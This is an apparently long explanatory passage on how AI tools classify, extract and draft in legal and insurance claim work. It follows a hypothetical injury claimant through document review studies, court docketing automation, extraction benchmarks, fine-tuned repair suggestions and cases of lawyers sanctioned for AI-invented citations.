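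Cormack and Grossman obtained the data and argue that the comparison is unfair. In the team's review, a document counted only if the software found it and a junior lawyer then agreed, whereas in the aiR review the software's label was enough. The junior lawyers rejected 34% of what the expert considered responsive, which limited the team's recall. With the junior lawyers' filter applied to both, aiR's recall falls to 59.5%, against the team's 64%. Without the filter, aiR's recall is 88% and the older software's is 97%. The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because the older software selected 34,409 of the 45,004 documents for the team, and high recall is easy when three-quarters of the collection is selected.

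Cormack and Grossman's more useful result came from a classifier trained on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' labels. It roughly matched aiR and let the user choose any balance of precision and recall, while aiR offered only two workable settings. Once the software had converted the documents to numbers, training and running the classifier took eight seconds. Cormack and Grossman developed this method themselves, so they are not neutral either. The hours saved are still impressive by anyone's account, and convenience is currently a stronger reason than accuracy to use prompted models in document review.

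How the team missed its own mistakes may matter more to a law firm than who won. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that the team's standard quality check, which sampled the documents the team had set aside, reported 100% recall, while a random sample of the whole collection showed 64%. When a reviewer wrongly rejected a responsive document, the software treated the rejection as correct and learned from it, and the check could not detect the error. The expert's labels were not perfect either. He changed ten of them to responsive after seeing aiR's reasoning on 151 disagreements, though nobody tested whether it had persuaded him to change labels that were already correct.

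American courts accepted technology-assisted review more than a decade ago. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* noted in January 2026 that no authority had yet declared generative AI a reasonable way to decide which documents are responsive.

### Automated docketing in court clerks' offices

When Keller's firm files her complaint electronically, a clerk's office has to check it, accept it and enter it on the docket. In Tarrant County, Texas, software does this for some filings. Tyler Technologies' *Robotic Processing Automation (RPA) in Tarrant County* (2024), a vendor's presentation to the state's Judicial Council, describes the steps. One program monitors the queue and locks each new filing. Another classifies the document, and a third compares its contents with what the filer typed into the form. The software then accepts, returns or rejects the filing and updates the docket.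 In one year, it handled 18,358 of the 93,593 filings in three of the county's courts, more than any single clerk.

The vendor highlights that only 1.19% of those filings were returned. This rate is a poor measure of accuracy, because returning a defective filing is correct and a filing that the software wrongly accepted would not be counted as returned.

*Improving document processing with automation*, from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), comes closer to giving an error rate. The software used in the Texas courts got about 60% right at first and almost 95% after learning from the clerks' data. NCSC's *AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025), which draws on an interview with the Texas courts' director of information services, says that staff found mistakes by reviewing the software's decisions. Both publications call the software's accuracy better than human performance, but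 neither gives a figure for the clerks. Like any overall accuracy figure, the 95% does not distinguish a clumsy docket description from a document entered in the wrong case. Staff spent less time checking as the system improved, which was the purpose of buying it, but fewer checks also make a later decline in accuracy harder to notice.

Clerks' offices have mostly managed this risk by starting with tasks where a mistake does little harm. An older Florida Bar News report describes an office that began with notices of hearings and requests for copies. *How Dallas County Scaled AI Without Sacrificing Oversight* (Sal, 2026), written for the vendor, reports that Dallas County, which receives nearly 200,000 bundles of filings a month, also began with lower-risk tasks. But even simple filings can be hard for the software. Tyler Technologies' *On the Docket* reports 85% accuracy on one county's simple,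 infrequent filings, or 15 errors in every 100, and presents this as a success.

Smart Cities Connect reports that in Charlotte County, Florida, staff review doubtful filings and the system learns from the changes they make. This is sensible, but if staff see only the doubtful filings, the system never learns from those it misclassified with a high confidence score. Adding a few randomly chosen filings to the manual queue each day would let the system learn from these errors too.

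Some of these products do more than classify. File & ServeXpress advertises a second phase in which its software accepts or rejects filings under the court's criteria, and staff review them afterwards. If a rejection takes effect before that review, the software has made a decision. Keller could then lose her claim if it rejects her complaint on the last day she can sue.

### Routing insurance claims

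Insurers classify whole claims as well as documents. A label such as "complex injury" or "fast track" can amount to a decision if it puts Keller in a slower queue or gives her a less experienced handler. Measured error rates for claim routing are hard to find. The closest comparison may be medicine, where clinics sort patients' messages by urgency.

*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) found that even the best language models it tested misclassified a substantial share of messages, and that the label for urgent review by a clinician was unreliable. It concludes that no model it tested should sort patients on its own. It suggests that clinics could explore accepting low-risk labels automatically when models agree, subject to audit, while a person checks every urgent label and every disagreement. The audit is essential because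 these checks would miss an urgent message that the models agreed was low-risk.

In claims, too, one kind of mistake is harder to notice. A handler who opens a bruised-knee claim in the complex queue will see the mistake at once and move it. If Keller's neck injury claim goes to the fast track, she may receive a small offer and sign a release before anyone notices. An insurer that counts only its handlers' corrections will see the first kind of mistake far more often than the second. A blind second check on a random sample of fast-track claims would find the second kind. The sample has to come from unsettled claims so that the insurer can still correct the mistakes.

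## Extracting facts into fields

The handler who values Keller's claim needs to know when her neck began to hurt, how long she was off work and whether she had neck trouble before the collision. The answers are somewhere in 400 pages of medical records, and extraction puts them in a table that takes a minute to read. But if the software makes up a date, it looks the same in the table as one the doctor wrote down.

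### From a scanned page to a set of fields

Suppose the records include a scanned letter from Keller's doctor with this paragraph:

> I saw Ms Keller on 11 March. Another car hit hers from behind on 3 March, and her neck became painful the next morning. She has been off work since 4 March. Her mother had neck surgery at the same age. Ms Keller's symptoms may be consistent with a whiplash injury. I have recommended six weeks of physiotherapy.

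The platform first converts the page image to text with optical character recognition (OCR), which identifies characters by their shapes. If the scan is faint, OCR can turn "3 March" into "8 March", and every later step then uses the wrong date. Some newer models read the image directly, but they can misread it too.

The model then receives the text with a schema, a list of the fields to fill. Each field has a name, a type (such as a date, an amount or a choice from a fixed list) and a description of what belongs in it. The descriptions matter because this short paragraph contains three dates, any of which could fit a field called "date". Fixed lists matter too. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to extract three fields from workers' compensation claims. The responses fitted the schema, but the model described injured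 body parts and causes in so many ways that grouping them required a codebook.

A good result for the letter would look like this:

| Field | Value | Source link leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Date of loss | 3 March | "hit hers from behind on 3 March" |
| Symptoms began | 4 March (calculated) | "painful the next morning" |
| Off work from | 4 March | "off work since 4 March" |
| Whiplash injury | Possible | "may be consistent with" |
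| Earlier neck surgery | Not found | Nothing |
| Scan result | Not found | Nothing |

Many platforms use constrained output to make the model follow the schema. As the model generates its answer, the software rules out any text that would break the required format, so the model can't put "early March" in a date field. The constraint can also cause failures. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 35 documents, and the constraint cut the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%. One reason was that the model companies' systems refused some schemas as too complex. All of them rejected a 31-field résumé schema that had worked in 26 of 42 attempts without the constraint. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but an office with a large schema should still try extraction with and without the constraint.

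Validation rules, which are ordinary code, then check the extracted values. For example, the date of loss must fall within the policy period, and the separate bills must add up to the stated total. If Pope's policy runs from January to December, the first rule will catch a misread year but not "8 March". A rule that rejects any treatment dated before the collision would be too strict, because it would throw out the January note on page 212 that recorded no neck pain. The software should therefore send any value that breaks a rule to a person, with the scan beside it, rather than delete or correct it.

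For the source link, the model returns the page and the words it relied on. Before showing the link, the platform can run a simple text search to check that the document contains those words. This catches invented quotations, although a real quotation may still not support the extracted value.

Finally, the schema needs a "not found" value. If "earlier neck surgery" allows only yes or no, constrained output forces the model to choose one, even though the letter supports neither. "Not found" also has to stay separate from "no", because the doctor not mentioning surgery on Keller is different from recording that she never had any. The value applies only to this letter. The result of her neck scan, for example, is in another document.

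Older extraction models often filled in fields that should have been left empty. For several years a standard test was CUAD, a set of commercial contracts with more than 13,000 expert labels in 41 categories, according to *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025). In *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, Tekin (2026) re-examined one older model and found that it answered 45.4% of the questions for which the experts had marked no answer. The model's settings were chosen to find 90% of the real clauses, which made it more likely to answer.

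### How a correctly formatted value can be wrong

A model can fill the date-of-loss field with a valid date that is wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured both format and accuracy on 5,000 questions about short Wikipedia passages. One of the better models, GPT-5.4, returned the correct format 99.97% of the time, but only 82.5% of its values were right. The true error rate is probably lower, because the scoring was strict and counted "United States" as wrong where the expected answer was "American". But some of the errors were real and hard to spot. In one meeting transcript, a product's target market was people aged 15 to 35, and a model recorded 25 to 35.

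Several different errors could occur with the doctor's letter:

| Error | What the field might show | A check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Date of loss: 8 March | Comparing it with the police report |
| Wrong person | Earlier neck surgery: yes | Opening the source link |
| Wrong date | Date of loss: 11 March | Opening the source link |
| Invented value | Scan result: normal | Searching for the quoted words |
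| Omission | No physiotherapy in the list of treatments | Comparing the list with the physiotherapist's bills |
| Inference recorded as a fact | Whiplash injury: confirmed | Reading the doctor's sentence |

Attributing a fact to the wrong person could cost Keller the most. If the software records her mother's surgery as hers, the handler has a reason to blame an old neck problem and make a lower offer.

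Inferences are harder to deal with because many of them are useful. The model can correctly infer from what the doctor wrote that the symptoms began on 4 March, even though she never stated it. But it has no basis for changing "may be consistent with" to "confirmed", and that mistake can spread to a demand letter drafted from the fields. A sensible schema requires the model to mark each value as copied or inferred, so that a reviewer knows which values involve reasoning.

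Models also differ in the kind of error they tend to make. In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) ran four models on the 510 CUAD contracts. Two of them, qwen3-32b and GPT-5.2, had almost the same rate of errors in the clauses they found, about 52%, but qwen3-32b more often dropped conditions that were in the contract, while GPT-5.2 more often added conditions that were not. Another AI model did the marking under strict rules, and nobody checked its verdicts against those of human experts, so the 52% deserves little trust. The difference in the kind of error was large and is more believable. For a law firm, an added condition is usually easier to find than a dropped one, because a reviewer can look for it in the contract and see that it isn't there.

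### Accuracy per field and per record

Vendors tend to quote accuracy per field, but a handler uses the whole record. If a record has 20 fields, each field is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole record is right about 67% of the time (0.98^20). Among 1,000 such records, there would be about 400 wrong values, spread over roughly 330 records.

Errors are rarely independent, so the same 98% field accuracy can mean very different results. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 scans are illegible and every field in them is wrong. That accounts for all 400 errors, and the other 980 records are perfect. Alternatively, 19 of the fields might always be right while the other is wrong in 400 records, leaving only 60% of the records wholly correct. If that field is the date of loss, the office has a serious problem that the average doesn't show. An office should ask for the accuracy of each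 important field as well as the share of records with no errors. In the test by Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.4 got 48.6% of the records wholly right.

Poor scans spoil several fields at once, so errors usually cluster in the same records, and the share of perfect records is then higher than it would be if errors were independent. But related errors can also hide each other. If the software misreads the date of loss in a doctor's letter as 8 March instead of 3 March and calculates the last day for suing from it, the deadline in the calendar will be five days late. A rule that compares the two dates won't catch the error, because they are consistent with each other. Comparing the date of loss with the police report is a much better test, because misreading the doctor's letter could not have affected the report.

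### A study of extraction from claim files

In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026) tested extraction on entirely synthetic injury claims. The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for actuaries, funded the study. A program called Synthea generated realistic patient histories, and a language model turned them into clinical notes and added phone transcripts, adjusters' notes, claimants' statements and settlement documents. All the documents were clean text, with no scans to misread. The researchers acknowledge that language models write in predictable patterns that other language models recognise well, so real files are likely to be harder.

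The researchers defined 36 fields and tested 14. A few were amounts, such as the total cost so far. Most were judgements, including the severity of the injury, the risk of litigation and the likelihood of settlement. These judgements belong more to the analysis stage than to copying facts. In one example from the study, a note about severe nerve pain in a patient who cannot walk unaided becomes injury severity "major", which is a reasonable inference but not something a doctor wrote.

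The main model was GPT-4o mini, from 2024. It read each document separately, and the software then combined the results for each claim. When documents disagreed, the software gave more weight to recent and authoritative ones. A settlement note had a weight of 1.0, a medical provider's letter 0.95, an adjuster's first notes 0.70 and a phone transcript 0.45. If Keller says on the phone that the pain has reached her arm, but her doctor's letter mentions only her neck, the software would give the letter more weight. It records how it resolved each conflict, but the record helps only if the handler reads it.

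The model also had to give its reasons and confidence, cite a source document, and mark each value as quoted or derived. According to the study, fields with fixed choices allowed "unknown" where the evidence was insufficient, but its published list of permitted values does not include "unknown" for any of the 14 tested fields. For instance, the field for whether the patient had recovered as far as possible allowed only true or false.

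The weakest part of the study is its comparison with people. Two pharmacists rated the model's output for 20 claims from 1 to 5 on ten measures, including accuracy, reasoning and safety, and their average scores were 4.01 and 4.22. These scores show that the pharmacists generally agreed with the output, but they don't measure the percentage of fields that were right. The pharmacists could read the documents, but they could also see the model's answers, and someone who is shown "moderate" may accept it even if they would have chosen "major" themselves. The test would have been stronger if the pharmacists had filled in the fields before seeing the model's answers.

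The two reviewers also differed from each other by at least two points on 38 of the 200 ratings, and a third person settled those cases. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.53. About 60% of the differences came from borderline cases between neighbouring severity categories. If two trained people cannot agree whether an injury is moderate or major, the software has no single correct value to extract.

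In a separate demonstration with 420 synthetic claims, Lieberthal and colleagues sorted the claims by extracted severity before estimating how much the insurer still had to pay. This cut the error in the estimate from 6.5% to 4.0%, or by about $20,000 on a true figure of $804,928. They did not test whether the improvement was statistically significant. Processing took 5 to 10 minutes and cost $0.50 to $5 per claim, so trying the method on real files would be cheap. The study is good evidence that such a system can be built but weak evidence of its accuracy, which still needs to be tested by comparing its results on real files with independent human coding.

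### What happens on long documents

Tests on real business documents give a better idea of how extraction fails. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in a separate benchmark also called *ExtractBench*, ran 14 systems in June and July on 370 documents with 4,869 pages, including insurance, healthcare, legal and bankruptcy papers. They scored each system with F1, which combines precision and recall into one figure. Four of the results, with the cost of processing 400 pages at the average price per page, were:

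| System | F1, up to 10 pages | F1, over 50 pages | Cost of 400 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus (specialised service) | 96.6% | 94.4% | $32 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 (coding agent) | 90.1% | 88.1% | $65 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 (coding agent) | 95.7% | 78.9% | $111 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (general model, one request) | 87.9% | 27.9% | $4 or less |

The coding agents write and run small programs to work through a document, which helps them reach the end. General models that must answer in one go often stop early. On long documents, the systems mostly dropped whole entries from lists and did not misread the ones they returned. A handler who checks the first ten treatments in Keller's list might find all ten correct even though the last thirty are missing.

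The company behind the top-ranked product also built the test, so its first place deserves some suspicion. For many of the real documents, the researchers also accepted a value as correct if several extraction systems agreed on it, so a mistake that all the systems made would count as a right answer. They used systems from different families because related ones share mistakes. Neither problem explains Gemini's fall from 87.9% to 27.9%.

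Models handle long documents much better when the schema asks for only a few facts. Ferguson and colleagues gave models loan contracts that averaged 137 pages and a schema of 13 fields. The four models that could accept files of that length got 81% to 87% of the fields right. With shorter financial reports and a schema of 369 fields, no model produced a valid output. Asking for Keller's date of loss is therefore safer than asking for a complete list of her treatments, and an office that needs the list should have the software build it a few pages at a time.

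Poor scans and handwriting affected some systems far more than others. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 71.1% on scanned documents and 74.2% on handwriting, while the top-ranked product scored about 94% on both. Facts may be even harder to extract from conversations. When Singh and colleagues asked models for facts from long meeting transcripts, the best model got only 23.7% of the values exactly right. Pope reported the collision by telephone, so the insurer should be careful with any fields its software fills from a transcript of that call.

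Zhang and colleagues also measured how well systems link values to their source. The best system scored 84.9% for giving a correct value with the right page, but 46.4% for also marking the right words on it. The general models and coding agents scored zero because they do not return locations unless someone adds that function. A link to the right page is often enough for a letter, but on a hospital bill with forty similar amounts, the reviewer still has to find the right one.

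### Finding what the software left out

Source links let reviewers check quickly for wrong values, but an omitted treatment, like the one in the January note that the summary left out, has no link to open. When the schema has a single field for a fact, "Not found" shows the gap, but confirming that the fact is missing could mean reading all 400 pages.

A model that often returns "not found" may be missing facts that are in the document. In the contract test by Yadav and Gurugubelli, Llama 3.3 had the highest overall accuracy and invented the smallest share of absent clauses (7.7%), but it missed 18.0% of the clauses that were present. It missed 52.8% of those built around a number, such as a cap on liability. Gemini 3 Flash missed only 4.5% of the clauses that were present but invented 19.1% of the absent ones. It is the better choice if a reviewer will open every source link, because the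 links expose its typical mistake, inventing a clause.

Having a model check its own work seems to reduce inventions more than omissions. Yadav and Gurugubelli had a fifth model review its extractions from 120 contracts in several roles, including one that challenged each answer and one that searched the contract again. Invented clauses fell from 524 to 287, but the share of real clauses missed fell only from 15.8% to 14.4%. The procedure required strong agreement before adding a clause, which may partly explain why the second improvement was so small. Every role also used the same model, so they probably overlooked the same passages. A model from another family might do better.

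Totals are a more reliable check, as long as they come from somewhere other than the extraction. If the cover sheet gives Keller's medical bills as $14,200 and the extracted bills add up to $13,350, then $850 is missing or wrong. The office can also compare two kinds of document, since each physiotherapy bill should have a matching treatment note. Finally, it can list every page that no source link leads to. Many of those pages will be blank forms and duplicates, but a person can skim them much faster than the whole file.

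None of these checks measures how often the software misses facts. For that, the office needs a blind second check on a sample of files, as it does for labels. If 20 files contain 30 relevant facts each and the software misses 5% of them, the check will find about 30 omissions, enough to show whether most are trivial or would change an offer.

For the few facts that matter most in a claim, a plain word search is often the best use of a reviewer's time. Searching Keller's records for "neck" and "cervical" takes a minute or two and will find the January note, as long as OCR has read page 212 correctly.

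## Suggesting actions and drafting text

Once Keller's dates, bills and treatments are in their fields, the platform can suggest a next step, such as requesting the scan of her neck, or a settlement range, such as $18,000 to $26,000. It can also draft the whole letter. The person reviewing these suggestions has very different choices with each kind.

### How far a suggestion narrows the choice

A suggested next step leaves the handler the most freedom. The handler can request the scan, ignore the suggestion or do something else first, and a pointless request wastes only a few minutes. The main risk is that the handler overlooks steps the software doesn't list. A handler who sees "request the scan" and "make an offer" may not think of asking the physiotherapist how Keller is recovering.

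A suggested amount covers only one question, but it is the main question in the claim, and the handler cannot properly judge the amount without valuing the claim again. If a fair figure would be $35,000 but the suggested range is too low, an offer of $26,000 can still look generous. Settlement valuation software, which insurers used long before language models, can have the same effect.

A finished draft contains dozens of choices. When the software drafts Keller's demand letter, it selects which injuries come first, which bills to include, how confidently to describe the whiplash and how much to ask for. If the draft leaves out her $3,100 in lost wages, a lawyer checking it for mistakes may find none, because every sentence is true. The same lawyer would have had to ask what Keller had lost if they had written the letter from scratch.

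Designers can leave more of the choice to the lawyer by showing the past settlements behind a suggested range, or by asking the lawyer to list the client's losses before displaying a draft. Bloomberg Law says in *Our Approach to AI* that it builds tools for one task at a time instead of producing the end work product, and that some of them abstain when they have no material on a question. Small suggestions are easier to check, but a lawyer who accepts several in a row can still end up with a letter that nobody planned as a whole.

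### A model that proposes car repairs

Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, trained a small model to propose repairs for car warranty claims, with the aim of helping adjusters approve claims faster. The model does not estimate the cost or decide whether the warranty covers the fault.

PCMI, which supplies software to insurers and car manufacturers, provided about 2.0 million claims. One of the four researchers works there. Each claim contains three short notes by the repair shop's technicians: the customer's complaint, the cause of the fault, and the correction, which is the repair they carried out. The model receives the complaint and the cause and generates the correction. The notes were full of shorthand, misspellings and billing comments, so the researchers expanded abbreviations, removed copied or irrelevant text, and dropped notes that were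 too damaged to use.

They started with a version of DeepSeek-R1 that has 8 billion weights, small enough for an insurer to run on its own computers without sending claims to an outside company. To fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of one task, they used a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The weights in one part of the model form a matrix W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A:

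W + (α/r)BA

Here r is the width of the thin matrices, and α controls how strongly they count. The researchers set both to 32, so the multiplier is 1. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while B and A together contain about 262,000. Training B and A therefore adjusts fewer than 2% as many numbers as training W itself would. The researchers scored the model only on the words of the correction, so training did not teach it to imitate complaints.

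For the main test, people compared the proposals with the recorded repairs in 200 claims. They gave each proposal a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and a score of at least 0.8 counted as accurate. The last column below combines the other results into a number of claims:

| Model | Correct format | Usable answers | Accurate, among usable answers | Usable and accurate, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
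| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 8% | 56.0% | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told which format to use | 6.5% | 29.5% | 64.4% | 38 |
| Qwen-Instruct, told which format to use | 86.5% | 97.5% | 62.1% | 121 |
| DeepSeek-R1, fine-tuned | 100% | 100% | 81.5% | 163 |

The original DeepSeek model did badly largely because its answers were unfocused and often reached the length limit before naming a repair. Qwen is a fairer comparison because it is similar in size and better trained to follow instructions, and the fine-tuned model still beat it by 42 claims. The paper describes roughly 80% of the evaluated cases as near-identical matches, which is a slight overstatement because a score of 0.8 allows minor omissions.

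The fine-tuned model was 92.0% accurate on claims with clear records, which GPT-4o-mini selected and people then checked. Adjusters also have to handle unclear claims, so 81.5% is the better guide to its accuracy in everyday use.

Mo and colleagues also compared their model with commercial ones on 1,500 claims, this time using software that measures how similar two texts are. The fine-tuned model passed the similarity threshold on 79.1% of claims, against 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 65.6% for GPT-4o mini and 47.2% for GPT-5.2. They conclude that training on the insurer's own claims matters more than model size. Such training probably does help, but it also taught the model the records' house style, which would raise its similarity score even where another model proposed the same repair. House style is likely part of the explanation, because GPT-5.2 scored well below GPT-4o mini, a much older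 model.

To find out what the failures looked like, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini score the fine-tuned model's proposals on those 1,500 claims, then examined the 81 that scored below 0.8:

| What was different | Number | Recorded repair | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wording | 19 | Replace tyre, with the reasons | Replace tyre |
| The level of detail | 16 | Replace panoramic roof track and shade | Replace sunroof assembly |
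| A repair was missing | 17 | Replace heater hose and engine | Replace engine |
| Right part, wrong action | 6 | Reseal timing cover | Replace timing cover |
| Wrong part | 23 | Replace oil filter adapter | Replace oil cooler |

So 46 of the 81 were plain mistakes, but the model probably made many more. The 81 make up 5.4% of the claims, while people scored 18.5% of their 200 claims below the same mark. If that sample was typical, people would have failed about 280 of the 1,500 proposals, and the AI judge passed roughly 200 of those, which nobody then examined. The table is useful for seeing what kinds of mistake the model makes, but it is a poor guide to how common each kind is.

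### What agreement with past handling proves

All these scores measure agreement with what a technician wrote down. For one group of claims, an outside standard supports the technicians' decisions. The American road safety regulator advises that a puncture in a tyre's sidewall generally cannot be repaired, so the shop should replace the tyre. Of 2,953 tyre claims that mentioned sidewall damage, only four ended in a repair. Fine-tuning on past claims made the suggestions safer here. The fine-tuned model proposed one repair, Qwen proposed 65 and the prompted DeepSeek model proposed 262. Mo and colleagues suggest that the general models were following common advice to motorists that punctures can often be patched.

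Most faults have no such simple rule, and the people who wrote the records had their own interests. A repair shop usually earns more by replacing a timing cover than by resealing it. If shops often replaced covers that only needed a new seal, a model trained on their records would learn to propose replacement, and the test would count those proposals as correct.

The rate at which a model agrees with recorded repairs does not show how often it is right, because some of those repairs may have been wrong. Suppose the recorded repair was right in 90% of claims and each fault has only one right repair. A model that matches the record in 81.5% of claims could then be right in anywhere from 71.5% to 91.5% of all claims. The lower figure applies if the model repeated every mistake in the record, and the higher figure applies if it chose the right repair wherever the record was wrong.

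A better test would be whether the car came back with the same fault. PCMI's data already link repeated visits, so the researchers could try this. An insurer could also pay independent mechanics to examine a sample of cars without seeing the record or the proposal.

Injury claims are harder to test, because an underpaid claimant doesn't come back. If Keller accepts $15,000 for an injury worth $24,000, she signs a release and the insurer's records show a claim that settled quickly and cheaply. A model trained on thousands of such settlements would suggest more like them, and its suggestions would closely match past handling. An insurer should have experienced outsiders value a sample of claims before it assumes its past settlements were correct.

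It is also not yet clear whether the repair suggestions help adjusters, because Mo and colleagues had not yet put the system into use. They plan to add more steps, including estimates of parts, labour and the insurer's reserves. An adjuster can add a missing heater hose to a list of repairs in a few seconds, but if the omission carries through to a cost estimate, the adjuster sees only a total that is too low.

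### Tests of legal research and drafting

Keller's demand letter relies mainly on facts from her file. If her case goes to court, her lawyer will also have to write briefs that cite statutes and earlier cases, and a language model can invent both. Legal research tools try to prevent this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches a database for relevant legal documents and gives them to the model with the lawyer's question. The model can then work from the text of a case instead of relying on what it learned in training.

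In 2024 some vendors were advertising their legal research tools as close to a complete solution to hallucination. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested that claim in *Hallucination-Free?*, a preregistered study using more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. The legal tools did better than GPT-4 on its own, but each still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

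At the lower rate of 17%, and if errors were independent, a lawyer who asked ten such questions for one brief would have about a 16% chance (0.83^10) of getting no hallucinations. Everyday questions may be easier, since the researchers chose theirs partly to expose weaknesses.

One of their examples, from a trial run that they left out of the results, shows why a source link is not enough. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the test from *Casey*, a Supreme Court case that the court had overruled in 2022. A lawyer who followed the link would have found a genuine judgment, and would have caught the mistake only by knowing or checking that it was no longer good law. Retrieval is difficult in law because two documents can use nearly the same words while only one applies in the place and year in question.

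Those percentages describe products from 2024, and vendors have since replaced the models behind them. Joanna Goodman reported in the *Law Gazette* in June 2026 that there were no reliable accuracy statistics for legal AI because the material is confidential. To find out how often its own tool is wrong, a firm could ask it 50 questions that its lawyers have already answered in finished matters.

Other researchers have tested people using the tools, which is closer to how a firm works. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to work with or without GPT-4 and had the results graded blind. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

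A second trial had a better result. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) found that Vincent, a legal tool that uses RAG, and o1-preview, a model that works through a problem before answering, both significantly improved the quality of students' work compared with using no AI. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan law school's magazine, 127 students from Michigan and Minnesota each did six tasks, such as emailing a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with Vincent and two with o1-preview, in random combinations. Because every student worked under all three conditions, a few unusually good students could not give one tool an unfair advantage.

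*How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, an Insurance Thought Leadership article by one of the researchers, argues that the right question is whether lawyers with AI outperform comparable lawyers without it. That is mostly right for a firm deciding whether to buy a tool, but an average can hide rare but very harmful mistakes. If a tool raised the average grade of 100 memos from 70 to 80 but put an invented case in two of them, the trial would look like a success, and lawyers who filed those two memos could face sanctions. The study's participants were also students doing set exercises, with no client or deadline to distract them.

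A lawyer who relies on drafts might also stop learning the law needed to check them. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes a later trial with about 100 students, in which AI improved overall performance by nearly 60% and using it in the early stages did not reduce their later understanding of the legal principles. This early result is reassuring, but it comes from a single exercise and is little evidence of how five years of reviewing drafts would affect a lawyer.

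### Why the lawyer answers for the draft

Keller's lawyer is responsible for the complaint, whoever drafted it. The duties of competence and supervision in the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 do not allow the lawyer to blame the software, so the lawyer has to know roughly what the tool gets wrong and check the draft accordingly.

The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, from June 2023, in which a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Eight days earlier, another American court had dealt with apparently AI-generated citations from a person without a lawyer, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025).

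The penalties can also affect clients. According to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, a federal judge barred a California lawyer from an insurance coverage case in Massachusetts after finding fictitious and inaccurate citations in three filings. The judge also ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs. The lawyer's clients, who had done nothing wrong, lost their chosen lawyer in the middle of a dispute.

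A London case from May 2026 shows how supervision can fail even in a firm experienced with legal AI. A junior lawyer at Pinsent Masons used an AI tool that the firm was piloting and submitted inaccurate material to the court. When the judge questioned a citation, the lawyer replied with another AI-generated explanation, which was also inaccurate. Goodman reports that the judge obtained the transcript of the lawyer's exchange with the tool, and that it contained repeated reminders to check citations against authoritative sources. The lawyers responsible for supervising the work did not know that their colleague had used AI, so they never saw the reminders. If the draft had been labelled as AI-written, they would at least have known to check it.

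Some firms avoid the problem by limiting what their own tools do. Addleshaw Goddard's in-house model does not answer legal questions and directs lawyers to the firm's research services instead. But lawyers can encounter AI outside approved tools. A senior Crown prosecutor in England cited an invented case to the High Court this autumn. The case came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

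Damien Charlotin, a lecturer and data scientist in Paris, keeps the most widely cited count of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It covers court decisions about material that generative AI invented, including a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The count rose from 149 in early June 2025 to 1,598 a year later, of which 1,115 were American. Ott (2026) reports in *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work* that a public database, apparently the same one, had passed 2,000 cases by late October 2026.

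The database's total will keep rising even if lawyers become more careful, because old cases stay in it. It grew by about four cases a day in the year to June 2026 and by about three a day from then to late October. Similarly, *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports research in which the number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. The problem is still large. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports 574 American cases for the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. None of these figures can be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without such errors.

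They also provide little information about case platforms. According to a separate analysis that Legal Reader cites, 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), an AFP report, adds that chatbots were the most common source of the invented material.

The same analysis divided 3,609 errors by type. About 53% were citations to cases that did not exist, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. A platform can catch most of the first group by looking up every citation in a legal database, and can check a quotation by searching the judgment for it. But a person has to read a real case to tell whether it supports the argument.

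An invented rule may be easier to catch than a bad clause. David Howorth of Avvoka, which makes contract software, points out in Goodman's article that anyone who checks can discover an invented rule, whereas a plausible clause can simply be wrong for the job. In court, the other side has a reason to look only for mistakes that hurt its own case. Pope's insurer will object if Keller's demand letter exaggerates her injury, but it has no reason to mention that the letter omits her lost wages. The published cases therefore record errors that opponents and judges noticed, and will rarely include omissions that hurt the lawyer's own client.

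### Garfield and approval by the client

Garfield, an English firm that recovers unpaid debts, takes drafting further than the platforms described so far. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield as the country's first purely AI-based law firm. Its software guides people and small businesses through the small claims process up to trial.

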